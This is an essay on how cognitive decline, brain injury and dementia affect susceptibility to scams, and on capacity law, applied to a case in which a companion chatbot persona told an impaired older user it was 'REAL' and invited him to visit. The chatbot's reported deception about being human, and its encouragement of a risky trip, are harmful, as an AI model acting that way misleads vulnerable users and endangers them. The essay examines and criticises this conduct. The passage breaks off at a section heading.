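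Working memory is the ability to hold several pieces of information in mind while using them. Psychologists often test it by reading out a string of digits and asking the person to repeat them in reverse order. A chatbot user needs working memory to weigh the message "I'm REAL" against a small "AI" label while thinking of a reply. A user with poor working memory may well answer the message and lose track of the label.

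Someone with impaired reasoning can remember that a woman replies within seconds at three in the morning, never phones and always says she lives nearby, yet not conclude that she may not exist. He may also fail to apply a lesson from one case to another, so that a warning about fake bank officials does not make him doubt a new girlfriend. Doctors group reasoning with planning, impulse control and the ability to change one's mind under the name executive function.

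Detecting deception also requires social judgment, a sense of what other people intend. Jason Karlawish, co-director of the Penn Memory Center, thinks that trouble with social judgment, as well as memory loss, may be among the earliest signs of diseases like Alzheimer's. Even healthy people have little to judge by online, where they can't see a face or hear a voice.

Several cognitive abilities seem to matter in detecting deception. In *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020) asked roughly 500 people with an average age of 74 to rate the credibility of six scams, such as a fake sweepstakes and a bogus investment. People with poorer memory, reasoning or processing speed found the scams more credible. These results were preliminary, and all six scams involved money or health products, not romance.

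However, more careful thought does not always help. In an experiment by Whitty, 261 British adults judged whether dating profiles were genuine. Those who took longer were less accurate, and those who described themselves as impulsive did better. Whitty suggests that an initial feeling of distrust may be worth following.

### Anosognosia

Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own impairment. It differs from denial, in which a person half knows about a problem and avoids thinking about it, although relatives may find the two hard to tell apart. It also comes in degrees, so someone may admit to a poor memory but insist it causes no trouble.

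Researchers measure how aware people are of their own memory problems by comparing what they say about their memory with test results or a relative's account. Incesoy and Düzel (2025) did this in *Diminished awareness, rather than hyperawareness, is more indicative for the progression* with 568 people who had either mild cognitive impairment or worries about their memory but normal test results. Over about four years, people who underestimated their problems were two to three times as likely to develop dementia as those who overestimated them, depending on the measure. But *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, a 2026 systematic review, found six studies that linked unawareness to later dementia and four that did not.

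People who are unaware that their memory is failing see no reason to take precautions against deception. A woman who knows about her memory problems can ask her daughter to look at a strange message, but one who believes her memory is fine has no reason to ask and may see her daughter's concern as interference.

Wongbandue was at least partly aware of his impairment, since he told Billie that he had had a stroke and was confused. But a person can know that he is often confused without recognising that he is confused about a particular woman.

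### Answers to questionnaires

Researchers cannot expose volunteers to a real fraud, so they mostly ask people about their habits or stage a harmless scam. Much of the questionnaire research comes from the Rush Memory and Aging Project in Chicago, which has given older volunteers cognitive tests every year since 1997. Participants rate their agreement with five statements on a seven-point scale. Slightly shortened, the statements are:

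- I answer the phone whenever it rings, even if I don't know the caller.
- I have difficulty ending a call, even with a telemarketer or a stranger.
- If something sounds too good to be true, it usually is.
- Con artists often target people over 65.
- I usually listen to what telemarketers have to say.

The score is the average of the five ratings, and a higher score means less awareness of scams. Agreeing with the statements about phone calls raises the score, and agreeing with the other two lowers it.

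Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, gave the questionnaire to 420 participants without dementia, whose average age was 83. They calculated how fast each person was declining from earlier cognitive tests, which covered an average of five and a half years. Faster decline predicted a higher scam score. The link held among the 334 people with no diagnosed impairment, although the evidence there was weaker (p = 0.037).

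The effect was small. Declining faster by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between participants, raised the score by as much as being five years older, which the study estimates at about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Participants answered the questionnaire only once, so the study cannot show that anyone's score rose as their cognition declined, despite the word "consequence" in its title. It does suggest that a person can become somewhat easier to deceive before a doctor would diagnose anything.

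Rush researchers later tested the reverse, whether low scam awareness predicts dementia. According to Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia*, Boyle's team followed 935 people without dementia for about six years. Roughly 150 developed Alzheimer's dementia and 255 developed mild cognitive impairment. 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019) gives a hazard ratio for dementia of 1.56 for each additional point on the scam score, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.21 to 2.01. At any given time, people with a score of 4 were therefore developing dementia at 1.56 times the rate of people with a score of 3, and a two-point difference gives a ratio of about 2.4 (1.56 × 1.56). The risk of mild cognitive impairment was 47% higher, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2019). In the brains of 264 participants who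 had died, the team found more of the changes typical of Alzheimer's disease in those who had scored badly.

These results make it plausible that the disease reduces caution before it noticeably affects memory. They do not make the questionnaire a test for dementia, since only 16% of participants developed it. Boyle told the Associated Press (2019) that mistakes in complex decisions do not necessarily mean that someone will develop dementia. Karlawish pointed out in an editorial that the study did not establish whether the people with low awareness had been scammed.

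The score also reflects more than cognition. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* (Han, Barnes and colleagues, 2021) compared 296 older Black adults with 296 older White adults of similar age, education and cognitive ability. The Black participants scored as if they were 16 years younger. They were more aware that con artists target older people, and less inclined to answer calls from unknown numbers. So the questionnaire partly measures learned caution, which a person with some decline may still have. Some of this caution can also be taught. *Ability to Detect Digital Risks* (December 2025) found that a course made older adults better at recognising misinformation, whether or not a cognitive test had indicated a higher risk of dementia.

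All these results depend on people describing themselves accurately, which is doubtful when their awareness may be impaired. Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021), in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, gave a different questionnaire to 50 older people in Kyoto with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and 51 without. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, although the title suggests they would. Within the impaired group, people with milder decline rated themselves as more vulnerable. Ueno and colleagues suggest that people with more severe decline may be safer because they have trouble understanding what a scammer is proposing.

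The more impaired people may instead have been at least as vulnerable but less aware of it. The study cannot settle this, because it did not include reports from their relatives. Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues (2026), in *Practical judgment in aging*, did survey relatives and friends. They studied 93 people in Omaha, of whom 30 were unimpaired, 33 had noticed a decline that tests did not detect, and 30 had mild cognitive impairment. The three groups rated themselves about the same on a version of the Rush questionnaire. But relatives and friends reported more lapses of judgment in the other two groups than in the unimpaired group, and people with mild cognitive impairment also did worse than unimpaired people on a direct test of everyday judgment. The estimates are rough, with about 30 people in each group, but they suggest that asking users how easily they are fooled would be a poor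 way to find those who need protection.

Like Ueno and colleagues, Sergeyev and colleagues suggest that vulnerability may rise and then fall as decline worsens, because people with severe impairment meet fewer strangers and handle less of their own money. This may be true of investment fraud, but severe decline may give less protection against a flirtatious chatbot, which is much easier to understand than an investment and costs nothing to answer.

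### Simulated scams

Staged scams record what people do, so they don't rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, secretly sent 182 adults 60 fake phishing emails over 30 days. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or entering personal information. The participants were aged 18 to 90 and had no known impairment. Older participants were more likely to open the emails, click or enter information, and were worse at telling phishing emails from safe ones in a laboratory task.

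Of the seven cognitive abilities the researchers tested, only working memory made a difference, and only in one subgroup. Older people with poor working memory were especially susceptible to deception if they carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The study included only 46 carriers of all ages, and the result was barely statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

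*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to a real fraud. The researchers invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and contacted 644 Rush participants, whose average age was 86, by mail, phone and, where possible, email. A live caller said there had been suspicious activity on the person's benefits file and asked for personal information. 441 people never answered or called back, 97 responded but were sceptical, and 106 (16.4%) went along with the caller. Nearly three-quarters of those 106 gave personal information.

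Dementia was much less common among the sceptics (4%) than among those who went along with the caller or those who never responded (14% in both groups).

| | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 82 | 562 |
| Answered or called back | 19 (23%) | 184 (33%) |
| Of those, went along with the caller | 15 (79%) | 91 (49%) |
| Went along, as a share of everyone contacted | 18% | 16% |

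People with dementia were less likely to respond, but those who did were much less likely to be sceptical. These differences nearly cancelled out, so overall they were deceived about as often as everyone else. Only 19 people with dementia responded, so the 79% is very approximate. But if the pattern holds, not answering the phone is an important protection for people with dementia. A companion chatbot bypasses that protection when it sits at the top of someone's inbox and answers a single stray letter, as Billie did.

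Yu and colleagues defined going along broadly, including people who revealed nothing but did not question the caller. When they excluded everyone with dementia, the remaining differences in cognition were not statistically significant, but the people who went along still had lower scam awareness.

### From a test result to a real loss

A questionnaire records how people describe their habits, while a simulation records how they react to a single scam attempt with nothing at stake. Real losses also depend on whether a criminal finds the person, whether the person has money or something else to lose, and whether anyone intervenes in time. The same person can therefore do badly on one measure and well on another.

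The measures agree only loosely. In the phishing study, the correlation between the laboratory task and the emails at home was −0.21 (negative because a high score is good on one and bad on the other), so each result accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. In Yu's experiment, 6.7% of those who went along with the caller said that they had been victims of fraud before, compared with 12.6% of the sceptics. The difference may be due to chance, but some people may never realise they were defrauded, or being defrauded may make people more careful.

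Victims' reports have similar problems. In *Self-Reported Fraud versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 934 people whom law enforcement had identified as victims of mass-marketing scams. They compared the answers with the US Postal Inspection Service's records of mail fraud. The characteristics associated with reporting many incidents differed in part from those associated with having many recorded incidents.

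Few studies follow people until a real fraud happens. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) used a large national survey of Americans over 50. They followed 304 people who had answered six questions in 2018 about how financially vulnerable they felt, and checked who reported a later fraud in 2022. Twelve of the 96 people with the highest vulnerability scores did, compared with two of the 103 with the lowest. The difference is clear, but there were only 19 cases in all, and most people with high scores reported no fraud. The survey did not record the type of fraud.

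None of these measures was designed for a case like Wongbandue's, where the loss was not financial. The research supports the claim that cognitive decline can make people less sceptical of strangers, but it does not show how much more likely an impaired user is to believe a chatbot's claim to be human, or to travel to meet it.

### Loneliness, depression and stroke

The evidence is mixed on whether loneliness helps explain why someone would believe in a partner they have never met. In the study by Beach and colleagues, lonelier people found the scams more credible, but in Yu's experiment, the people who went along with the caller were no lonelier than the rest. DeLiema and colleagues found that lonelier victims reported more incidents, while the official records showed more incidents for people with less social contact, who do not necessarily feel lonely.

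Loneliness may affect where people spend their time more than how well they detect deception. *Do we need to know about cyberscams in neurorehabilitation?* (Gould, Carolan and Ponsford, 2022) cites a large European study in which people who used online dating tended to be lonely whether or not they had been defrauded. Loneliness made no difference in Yu's experiment, perhaps because a fake official who telephones at random reaches lonely people and others alike. Companion chatbots attract people who want company, so loneliness probably matters more with them.

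The findings on depression conflict in the same way. Beach and colleagues linked it to vulnerability, and Yu and colleagues found no link. Fraud also makes people depressed, so researchers who find depression among victims in a survey cannot tell whether it came before or after the fraud.

Most of this research examines gradual decline, but a stroke happens suddenly, and its effects depend on which part of the brain it damages. A stroke survivor may speak and remember well but struggle to plan or judge risks. Studies of ageing often exclude stroke survivors. Sergeyev and colleagues excluded people with a stroke visible on a brain scan, and Ueno and colleagues excluded anyone with a brain injury. Their results may therefore not apply to Wongbandue, whose difficulties began with a stroke, although his recent confusion may have had another cause.

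### Romance fraud after a brain injury

The research closest to his situation concerns acquired brain injury, which includes strokes and head injuries. Gould and colleagues surveyed 101 clinicians and support workers in Australia and New Zealand. Just over half had a client with a brain injury who had encountered an online scam, and 48% of the 52 scams they described were romance scams. The clinicians thought most of these clients were less than half aware of being deceived, and only about a fifth of the clients had discovered the scam themselves. The clinicians rated lack of insight, poor planning and problem-solving, and loneliness highest among the factors that had made the clients vulnerable.

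Chew, Ponsford and Gould (2024), in *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, interviewed 20 Australian clinicians and service providers about 34 scams, half of which involved a supposed romance or friendship. One client travelled alone to Africa with 50 Australian dollars to meet a scammer she believed was her boyfriend. She spent a week in a hotel room without food, and the Australian Federal Police had to rescue her. When her occupational therapist later described the danger she had been in, she replied, "Really? I didn't see that." The therapist attributed this to the client's brain injury.

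The interviews also show why advice may fail. One man could remember a safety rule when somebody prompted him, but did not think of it in the heat of the moment. Another had agreed to stop contacting a scammer but still wanted a relationship so badly that he saw her as the only solution. When a psychologist told one woman the truth about her online friend, she was briefly angry with them for ruining the friendship. Unimpaired victims of romance fraud react in similar ways, so a brain injury may strengthen an ordinary reaction more than it creates a new one.

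This evidence is thin. Nearly all of it is second-hand, from clinicians who remembered striking cases and may have volunteered because they had seen some. The survey did not test the clients' cognition or compare them with similar people who had no brain injury. In *They just say how stupid I was for being conned*, Gould, Carminati and Ponsford (2021) spoke to victims directly, but only to seven, along with six people close to them. Chew and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested whether cognitive impairment after a brain injury makes people more susceptible to scams. In *Co-developing 'The CyberABIlity Scale' to assess vulnerability to cyberscams*, Carminati reports that researchers had no suitable way to measure this susceptibility and describes an attempt to create one.

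There is even less evidence about romance fraud in people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. In the Omaha study of 93 people, a relative or friend mentioned one romance scam, in which a woman tried to open a bank account for someone.

### Why age is a poor substitute for impairment

This research's own figures are evidence against seeing everyone over 70 as gullible, although one could reasonably object that it encourages that view. In Yu's experiment, where the average age was 86, only 13% of participants had dementia, and 91 of the 106 people who went along with the caller did not have it. Protecting only people with a dementia diagnosis would have missed most of those who were deceived.

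Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, conclude that researchers have reached no consensus on whether older people fall for fraud more often. Age did not predict later fraud in the study by Leguizamon and colleagues, though with 19 cases it could have missed a modest effect. *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond* states that age alone does not determine susceptibility, but that people with mild cognitive impairment are more likely to fall victim than others of their age. Even cognition may explain less than one would expect, as *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* cites research in which differences in decision-making ability did not account for the differences between age groups.

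Younger adults can be impaired too, and a company that looked only for older users would overlook them. The clients in Gould's survey were 46 on average, and most had a head injury. In *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues linked fraud to poor working memory, weak impulse control and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some people have had difficulties all their lives, rather than declining from an earlier level. In *Safer Online Lives*, a 2025 survey of 104 adults with intellectual disabilities, a third said that someone they had never met face to face had asked to meet them.

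### How people with dementia understand a chatbot

Research on conversational technology in dementia care has so far shown little about whether users know what they are talking to. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (2025), 11 people with dementia and 11 caregivers tried Amazon's Alexa and two robots, one of them on a screen. Most liked them, and 80% agreed that Alexa could improve social skills. The questionnaire covered sociability, usefulness, ease of use and trust, but answers about trust do not show whether a person knew they were talking to a machine.

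Confusion does not always make people credulous. *Conversational System as Assistant Tool in Reminiscence Therapy* describes an earlier trial in which a robot gave ten people with dementia spoken instructions for everyday tasks. The most confused tended to ignore it. They may well react differently to a flirtatious text message, because it requires nothing difficult of them and looks just like a message from a friend.

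People without cognitive impairment can also find a chatbot's company convincing. In *Caring over computing*, a 2026 study of dementia-care professionals, one participant said that using ChatGPT felt like personal contact and saw no problem in offering it to someone who was lonely. This participant knew that ChatGPT was software, but someone with dementia might have the same feeling without knowing that, or might know it in the morning and forget it by the evening.

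Researchers could test this fairly simply by letting people with a diagnosis chat with a clearly labelled companion, then asking them who wrote the messages and whether they could visit that person. Asking again a few days later would show what they still remembered.

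## What capacity assessment requires, and what it implies for a chatbot

A person who does badly on a memory test may still be able to decide whom to visit. Doctors and courts call this ability decision-making capacity. They assess it for a particular decision at a particular time, and they look at how the person decides rather than what they choose. Most of the rules for assessing capacity come from hospitals and social care, but they also help show what someone needs in order to decide whether to meet a companion chatbot's persona.

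### The four abilities

In the United States, most assessments look for four abilities, which Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment*, identified in the legal standards for competence. Nearly twenty years later Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, applied them to a 75-year-old woman with diabetes who refuses to let surgeons amputate a gangrenous leg below the knee. Her reasons are that her life has been long enough and that she would like her body to be whole when she dies. Her doctor has noticed that she is increasingly confused and seems depressed. To judge whether she can make this decision, the doctor looks for:

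- **Understanding.** She can explain in her own words what is wrong, what the surgeon proposes and what the alternatives are.
- **Appreciation.** She accepts that this information applies to her. A patient who knows that gangrene can kill but insists that her own black foot is healthy has understanding without appreciation.
- **Reasoning.** She can compare the options and give reasons for preferring one.
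- **Expressing a choice.** She can say what she wants, and does not keep reversing it because of her illness.

If she has all four abilities, she may refuse the operation even though she will probably die. Appelbaum would expect her to show those abilities relatively well because her life is at stake. Some commentators object to this sliding scale, which makes it easier to overrule people on the decisions that matter most to them. But a single standard would be either too strict for small choices or too lax for fatal ones.

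A diagnosis alone does not establish whether a person has capacity. According to Appelbaum, more than half of people with mild to moderate dementia may have an impaired ability to consent to treatment, but many others can consent. After a stroke, capacity depends on the location and size of the brain damage.

Without guidance, doctors are not good at these judgments. In one study that Appelbaum cites, five physicians rated patients' competence from videotaped assessments, and their agreement was no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.46 when researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply. Structured interviews are more reliable still. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) introduced the best-known one, which takes about 20 minutes and produces scores for all four abilities. The assessor must still combine those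 scores with other evidence.

A 2008 handbook for psychologists from the American Bar Association and the American Psychological Association, *Assessment of Older Adults with Diminished Capacity*, recommends looking beyond these abilities. The psychologist should also consider the medical cause, the person's mood and long-held values, the risks of the decision, and anything that might improve the person's capacity. Knowing the person's values helps the assessor judge an odd choice. A large gift to a church calls for more questions if the donor is a lifelong atheist than if she has given to it all her life.

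### The Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out the test for capacity in England and Wales. It begins with principles that limit when anyone may overrule an adult. An adult must be assumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, and an unwise decision alone does not prove incapacity.

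Under section 2 of the Act, a person lacks capacity only if they cannot make the decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Age, appearance or a medical condition alone cannot establish a lack of capacity. Under section 3, the person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. This information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. Assessors must explain it in a form that suits the person, such as simple language or pictures. A person who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity.

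The test applies to one decision at a time, so the same person can pass it for one matter and fail it for another. In 2016 a court found that W, a woman with learning difficulties, could not consent to sex or marriage. In 2025, after years of specialist teaching, she regained the right to decide about both, but everyone involved agreed that she still lacked the capacity to decide whom to have contact with (Chambers and Partners, *Re W a case about capacity autonomy and support*).

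### Supported decision-making

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges this approach. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states should stop using tests of mental capacity to remove people's right to decide. In its view, supported decision-making, which means helping people make their own decisions, should replace systems in which someone else decides for them. If nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own idea of the person's best interests.

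The United Kingdom has ratified the convention but has not made it part of domestic law. English judges try to read the Mental Capacity Act consistently with it, though the Act still lets others decide for a person who fails the test. Many lawyers and doctors doubt that a country could do without this power, because some people cannot form or express a decision even with excellent help.

An Australian tribunal respected the wishes of a romance fraud victim by letting her keep giving some of her money to the scammers. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2024) describe the case in *Mental Capacity Report*. The woman, known as EAD, lacked capacity to manage her money and spent her whole allowance on online scammers. People had told her that the scammers were deceiving her and had offered her other company, but she wanted to continue. The law in Victoria allows others to override a person's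 will and preferences only when this is necessary to prevent serious harm. The tribunal therefore approved her administrator's practice of giving her 150 Australian dollars a fortnight to spend as she liked, even on the scammers, while protecting the rest of her income. It recognised that the conversations gave her some real joy.

The tribunal could respect her wishes without accepting the deception. Her supporters had already told her the truth, and the administrator later limited the damage. Critics and defenders of capacity tests disagree about what should happen when a person cannot use the truth to make a decision, but both require others to help the person understand it.

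### What a person must understand online

In February 2019 Mr Justice Cobb gave two linked judgments on the use of the internet and social media. He was sitting in the Court of Protection, which decides matters for adults who may lack capacity. One judgment concerned Mr A, a man with learning disabilities who had shared intimate photographs. The other concerned Miss B, a 31-year-old woman with a learning disability and epilepsy. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Mental capacity for social media and the internet* (2019), she looked for boyfriends online and quickly told them that she loved them and wanted to meet. One of the men, Mr C, was a 71-year-old convicted sex offender.

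Cobb treated internet use as a separate decision from care or contact, partly because it matters so much to disabled people. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, social media and the internet* reproduces his list of what a person must be able to understand. In shortened form:

- Other people may share what you post more widely, without your knowing or being able to stop it.
- Privacy and location settings can limit this on some sites.
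- Rude or offensive material may upset people.
- Strangers you talk to online "may not be who they say they are", and a "friend" may not be friendly.
- Some of them may lie to you, exploit you or want to harm you.
- Looking at or sharing extremely offensive material may be a crime.

He deliberately left out the risk that internet use can be addictive or psychologically harmful, since many people with capacity never consider it or do not care. By the same reasoning, a court could find that an adult has capacity to decide to use a companion chatbot even if they do not understand that it might make them emotionally dependent.

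Cobb found that Mr A lacked capacity to make decisions about the internet. He made only an interim finding about Miss B, because she had not yet had all practicable help. The Times reported that social workers could stop "vulnerable people" using social media. The Transparency Project, a legal education charity, pointed out in response that many vulnerable people have capacity, and that the court cannot use the Act to decide for them.

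The fourth point on the list is the closest the case law comes to Billie, but it concerns people who lie about themselves and does not mention the possibility that there is no person. A later court could add this, because the Court of Appeal held in Miss B's case that such lists are only guidance to adapt to the facts, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Sex, social media and ‘silos’* explains. Discussing consent to sex, the court also said that an assessment is "not a general knowledge test". The question is whether the person can understand the information once somebody explains it.

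If courts expected people to detect that a chatbot's persona was software, many unimpaired adults would fail, as most of the volunteers in Gressel's week-long experiment probably would have. A fair test would assess only whether the person can understand that an online friend might be a computer program and use that information when deciding what to do.

### Cases about contact and online romance

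Deciding whom to meet is separate from deciding whether to go online. *Relevant Information for Different Categories of Decisions*, guidance for social workers and clinicians by Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2024), summarises what the courts consider relevant. It lists first whom the contact will be with, and describes that person's identity as "crucial". The other factors include the nature of the relationship, where the meeting would take place, how long it would last, and any risk the other person poses. Assessors should ignore dangers that nobody has reason to expect in the particular case.

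Judges have sometimes struggled to reconcile their findings about a person's capacity to make different decisions. Cobb found that Miss B lacked capacity to decide about contact with others but could decide where to live, including whether to move in with Mr C. The Court of Appeal agreed with the local authority that these findings were flawed, because he had assessed overlapping decisions separately, in "silos".

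A risky meeting does not prove incapacity. *WBC v Z and others* (39 Essex Chambers, 2016) concerned a 20-year-old woman with Asperger's syndrome who had made a potentially dangerous trip to see friends she had met online. She could describe in evidence the precautions she had taken, so the judge, Cobb, treated the trip as a sign that she did appreciate risk and refused to declare that she lacked capacity.

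In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, Cobb (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about a 31-year-old woman who asked the court to call her Stitch. She had a mild intellectual disability and a strong need for other people's approval, and had planned to meet strangers from the internet for sex. In June 2023, after she had had years of support, Cobb found that she could make most decisions for herself. Within nine days staff recorded a safeguarding incident, and in August a man she had met online came to her home in the early hours after she had given him the address. In 2025 Cobb decided that she could not use or weigh the risks of contact with others, because her need for a relationship overwhelmed what she knew about those risks.

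The two women differed more in how they decided to act than in what they did. Z had thought about the danger, whereas Stitch could name dangers but did not apply them to her own situation. Z, Stitch and Miss B all had lifelong conditions, so their cases apply only by analogy to someone whose judgment declined late in life.

### Undue influence

Even a person with capacity can make a choice that is not really theirs. In English law, undue influence is the abuse of another person's trust or dependence, and a court can cancel a gift or contract obtained this way. It may presume undue influence if the victim trusted the other person and the transaction is hard to explain otherwise, such as when a patient signs over her house to her carer.

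Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Coercive control, capacity and the resolution of an ethical dilemma* describes the clearest recent case involving romance, dementia and influence together. BU, a wealthy 70-year-old woman with vascular dementia, had formed a relationship with NC, a man nearly 20 years younger with convictions for fraud, theft and blackmail. She prepared to sell much of her investment portfolio to join his property plans. When she saw the evidence of his past, she still could not consider that his motives might be bad. In 2021 Mrs Justice Roberts held that NC's control and BU's impairment together left BU unable to decide about contact with him, even after an injunction had forbidden contact for more than a year. The judge barred NC from further contact.

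Roberts appears to have accepted that BU had capacity to marry, but also made an order against a forced marriage, because BU would not have realised that her consent was not free. Where the Mental Capacity Act does not apply, English judges can sometimes use a residual power, the inherent jurisdiction, to protect adults who cannot choose freely because they are under pressure. In the Court of Protection case *Leicester CC v MPZ* (2019), a council believed that certain men put a woman at risk, and asked the judge to consider using this power if she turned out to have capacity.

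Billie fits this pattern poorly. The doctrine normally involves somebody who knowingly takes advantage of trust, and Bue's trip was not a gift or contract that a court could cancel. A thousand words of chat also did not resemble NC's years of control. Deception describes what happened to Bue more accurately. A persona that has talked to a lonely user every day for a year, and pleads with him not to leave, comes closer to undue influence. California's elder abuse statute lists affection among the tactics of undue influence, and courts must also consider whether the influencer knew or should have known that the victim was vulnerable. Bue had told Billie about his stroke, but a court would first have to decide whether a company knows what a user tells its chatbot.

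### The decision to visit Billie

Nobody assessed Bue's capacity before he left for New York. An example can show how an assessor might have approached his decision, but not what they would have concluded.

Bue's decision was whether to travel to New York on the evening of 25 March to visit Billie. Under the guidance about contact, the relevant information starts with who Billie is, and includes where he would be going, the danger of getting lost at night, and what would happen if he stayed at home. Appelbaum advises examiners to make sure the person has this information before any testing. That evening, neither Bue nor anyone in his family knew that Billie was a computer program and that there was nobody at the address. Even if Linda had found a psychiatrist to assess him within the hour, the psychiatrist would have asked about Billie as if she were a real woman.

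| Ability | A question for Bue | What the known facts suggest | What "I'm REAL" did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Who is Billie, and what will you find at her address? | Unknown, since nobody explained it to him | Gave him a false answer to the most important question |
| Appreciation | What could go wrong for you on the way? | He had told Billie he was confused, but set off alone after dark | Made him expect somebody to be there if he ran into difficulty |
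| Reasoning | Why go tonight, and not ask her to visit you or go with your son? | He had earlier wanted to slow things down, but he would not discuss the friend with his family | Removed the best reason for staying at home |
| Expressing a choice | Have you decided? | Yes, and he held to it all day | Nothing |

An assessor who knew the truth would then have explained it to him simply. If he had understood and unpacked his bag, his main problem would have been missing information. If he had forgotten the explanation within minutes, or agreed that some accounts are fake but insisted that Billie's was not, that would have been some evidence of incapacity, though not conclusive, because unimpaired victims of romance fraud also reject true warnings. Under the English Act, the assessor would also have had to show that an impairment of his mind or brain was the reason he could not make the decision.

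The rule about brief retention also works less well for a journey than for signing a form. Bue might have understood the explanation in his kitchen and forgotten it by the time he reached the station. Some English judges deal with this by distinguishing a single decision from a continuing series of decisions. Cobb did so for decisions about Stitch's home, care and contact with her mother. He accepted that she sometimes appeared to have capacity, but concluded that she could not manage these matters over time. An assessor might likewise consider how a man whose confusion comes and goes would manage over time.

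Suppose the chatbot sends the same messages to a 40-year-old accountant with no impairment. She believes them, plans the trip carefully and tells a friend where she is going. She can explain what she has heard, apply it to herself, compare her options and state her choice, so any assessor would find that she has capacity, even though nobody will be there to meet her when she arrives.

This is because capacity is only part of a valid choice. Appelbaum lists three requirements for informed consent: somebody must disclose the appropriate information, the patient must be competent, and the choice must be voluntary. The accountant lacks the information, though she could have understood the truth if the chatbot had told her. A false answer to "Are you real?" therefore harms any user who relies on it, and we can object to it without proving that the user is impaired. Impairment affects how likely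 the user is to check the answer, whether a later correction will help, and how dangerous the trip is.

Informed consent is a duty of doctors, and the comparison with medicine does not create a legal duty for chatbot companies. Nobody owes a stranger on the internet a full account of themselves, and people make decisions on partial information every day. But Bue asked about the one fact on which the visit depended, and the chatbot answered falsely.

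Even if Meta's label and notice had disclosed that the chatbot was an AI, as Meta could argue, the chatbot contradicted them by claiming to be human. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient a leaflet about the risks of an operation and then tells her there are none has not informed her.

### Why a chatbot cannot perform an assessment

A chatbot could easily ask the questions in the table, but it would have to judge capacity from little besides the user's answers. Stitch's case shows that answers can mislead. A forensic psychiatrist, Rebecca O'Donovan, had assessed her at least six times since 2019, and found in May 2023 that she had gained capacity to decide about contact and the internet. Social workers later said that Stitch could "talk the talk". She had learned words like "risk" and "vulnerability" but could not explain why a particular action was risky. Cobb criticised O'Donovan's next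 report for relying largely on two video meetings, and advised assessors to check their conclusions against how the person functions in daily life and, if possible, with people who know the person well.

A companion chatbot usually has no such people to ask. A user may type "I know you're only an AI" because he has seen the phrase in the app, and still expect to meet the persona on Saturday. Conversely, an unimpaired user who types badly, writes in a second language or enjoys an elaborate fantasy could easily look impaired in a transcript. Even if software could reliably recognise signs of impairment, that would not show that the impairment made the user unable to take this particular decision.

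The chatbot would also have a conflict of interest. NC told the court that BU could make her own choices, and if the court had believed him, he could have kept seeing her. A persona that judged whether a user was capable of deciding to visit it would be in much the same position, because it would be acting for a company that may profit from the relationship. A secret test would also be hard to defend, since Appelbaum says that patients should generally know the purpose of an assessment, even though they need not consent to it.

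The chatbot's assessment would also have no authority. In the United States, only a court can formally declare a person incompetent, although doctors make most everyday decisions about capacity. A chatbot that wrongly concluded that a user had capacity might carry on with an invitation it should have withdrawn. If it wrongly concluded that the user lacked capacity, it might restrict an adult who had nobody to appeal to.

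The chatbot can still follow several of the principles, because most of them apply before anyone has made an assessment:

- **Assume capacity.** It should not shut out a user or talk down to him because he is 76 or mentions a stroke. This assumption concerns his ability to decide, so it cannot justify giving him false information to decide with.
- **Offer support first.** It can give the facts that a decision depends on in short, plain sentences: it is a computer program, it has no apartment, and nobody will be waiting.
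- **Allow unwise choices.** A user who knows the truth may want to spend every evening talking to a persona, as EAD wanted to keep talking to her scammers. Others may think this a waste of time, but that is no evidence that he cannot choose it.
- **Consider one decision at a time.** A user who muddles the plot of a shared story needs no protection from the muddle. If he muddles the story with a train timetable, the chatbot should deal with the trip, and need not treat him as incapable of everything else.

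The English Act requires people to try to help someone make a decision before they conclude that he cannot make it. For a user who is about to visit a chatbot persona, that help starts with telling him that the persona is not a real person. A company should therefore tell users the truth without waiting for proof of incapacity.

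## Whether a companion may ever say it is human or offer to meet

Even if companies owe every user the truth, a companion might sometimes be justified in saying it is human. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a lighthouse keeper already knows it is a chatbot, and wants it to talk like a man who lives in a lighthouse. People mostly disagree about who may set the truth aside, and whether they can do so permanently.

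### Four positions

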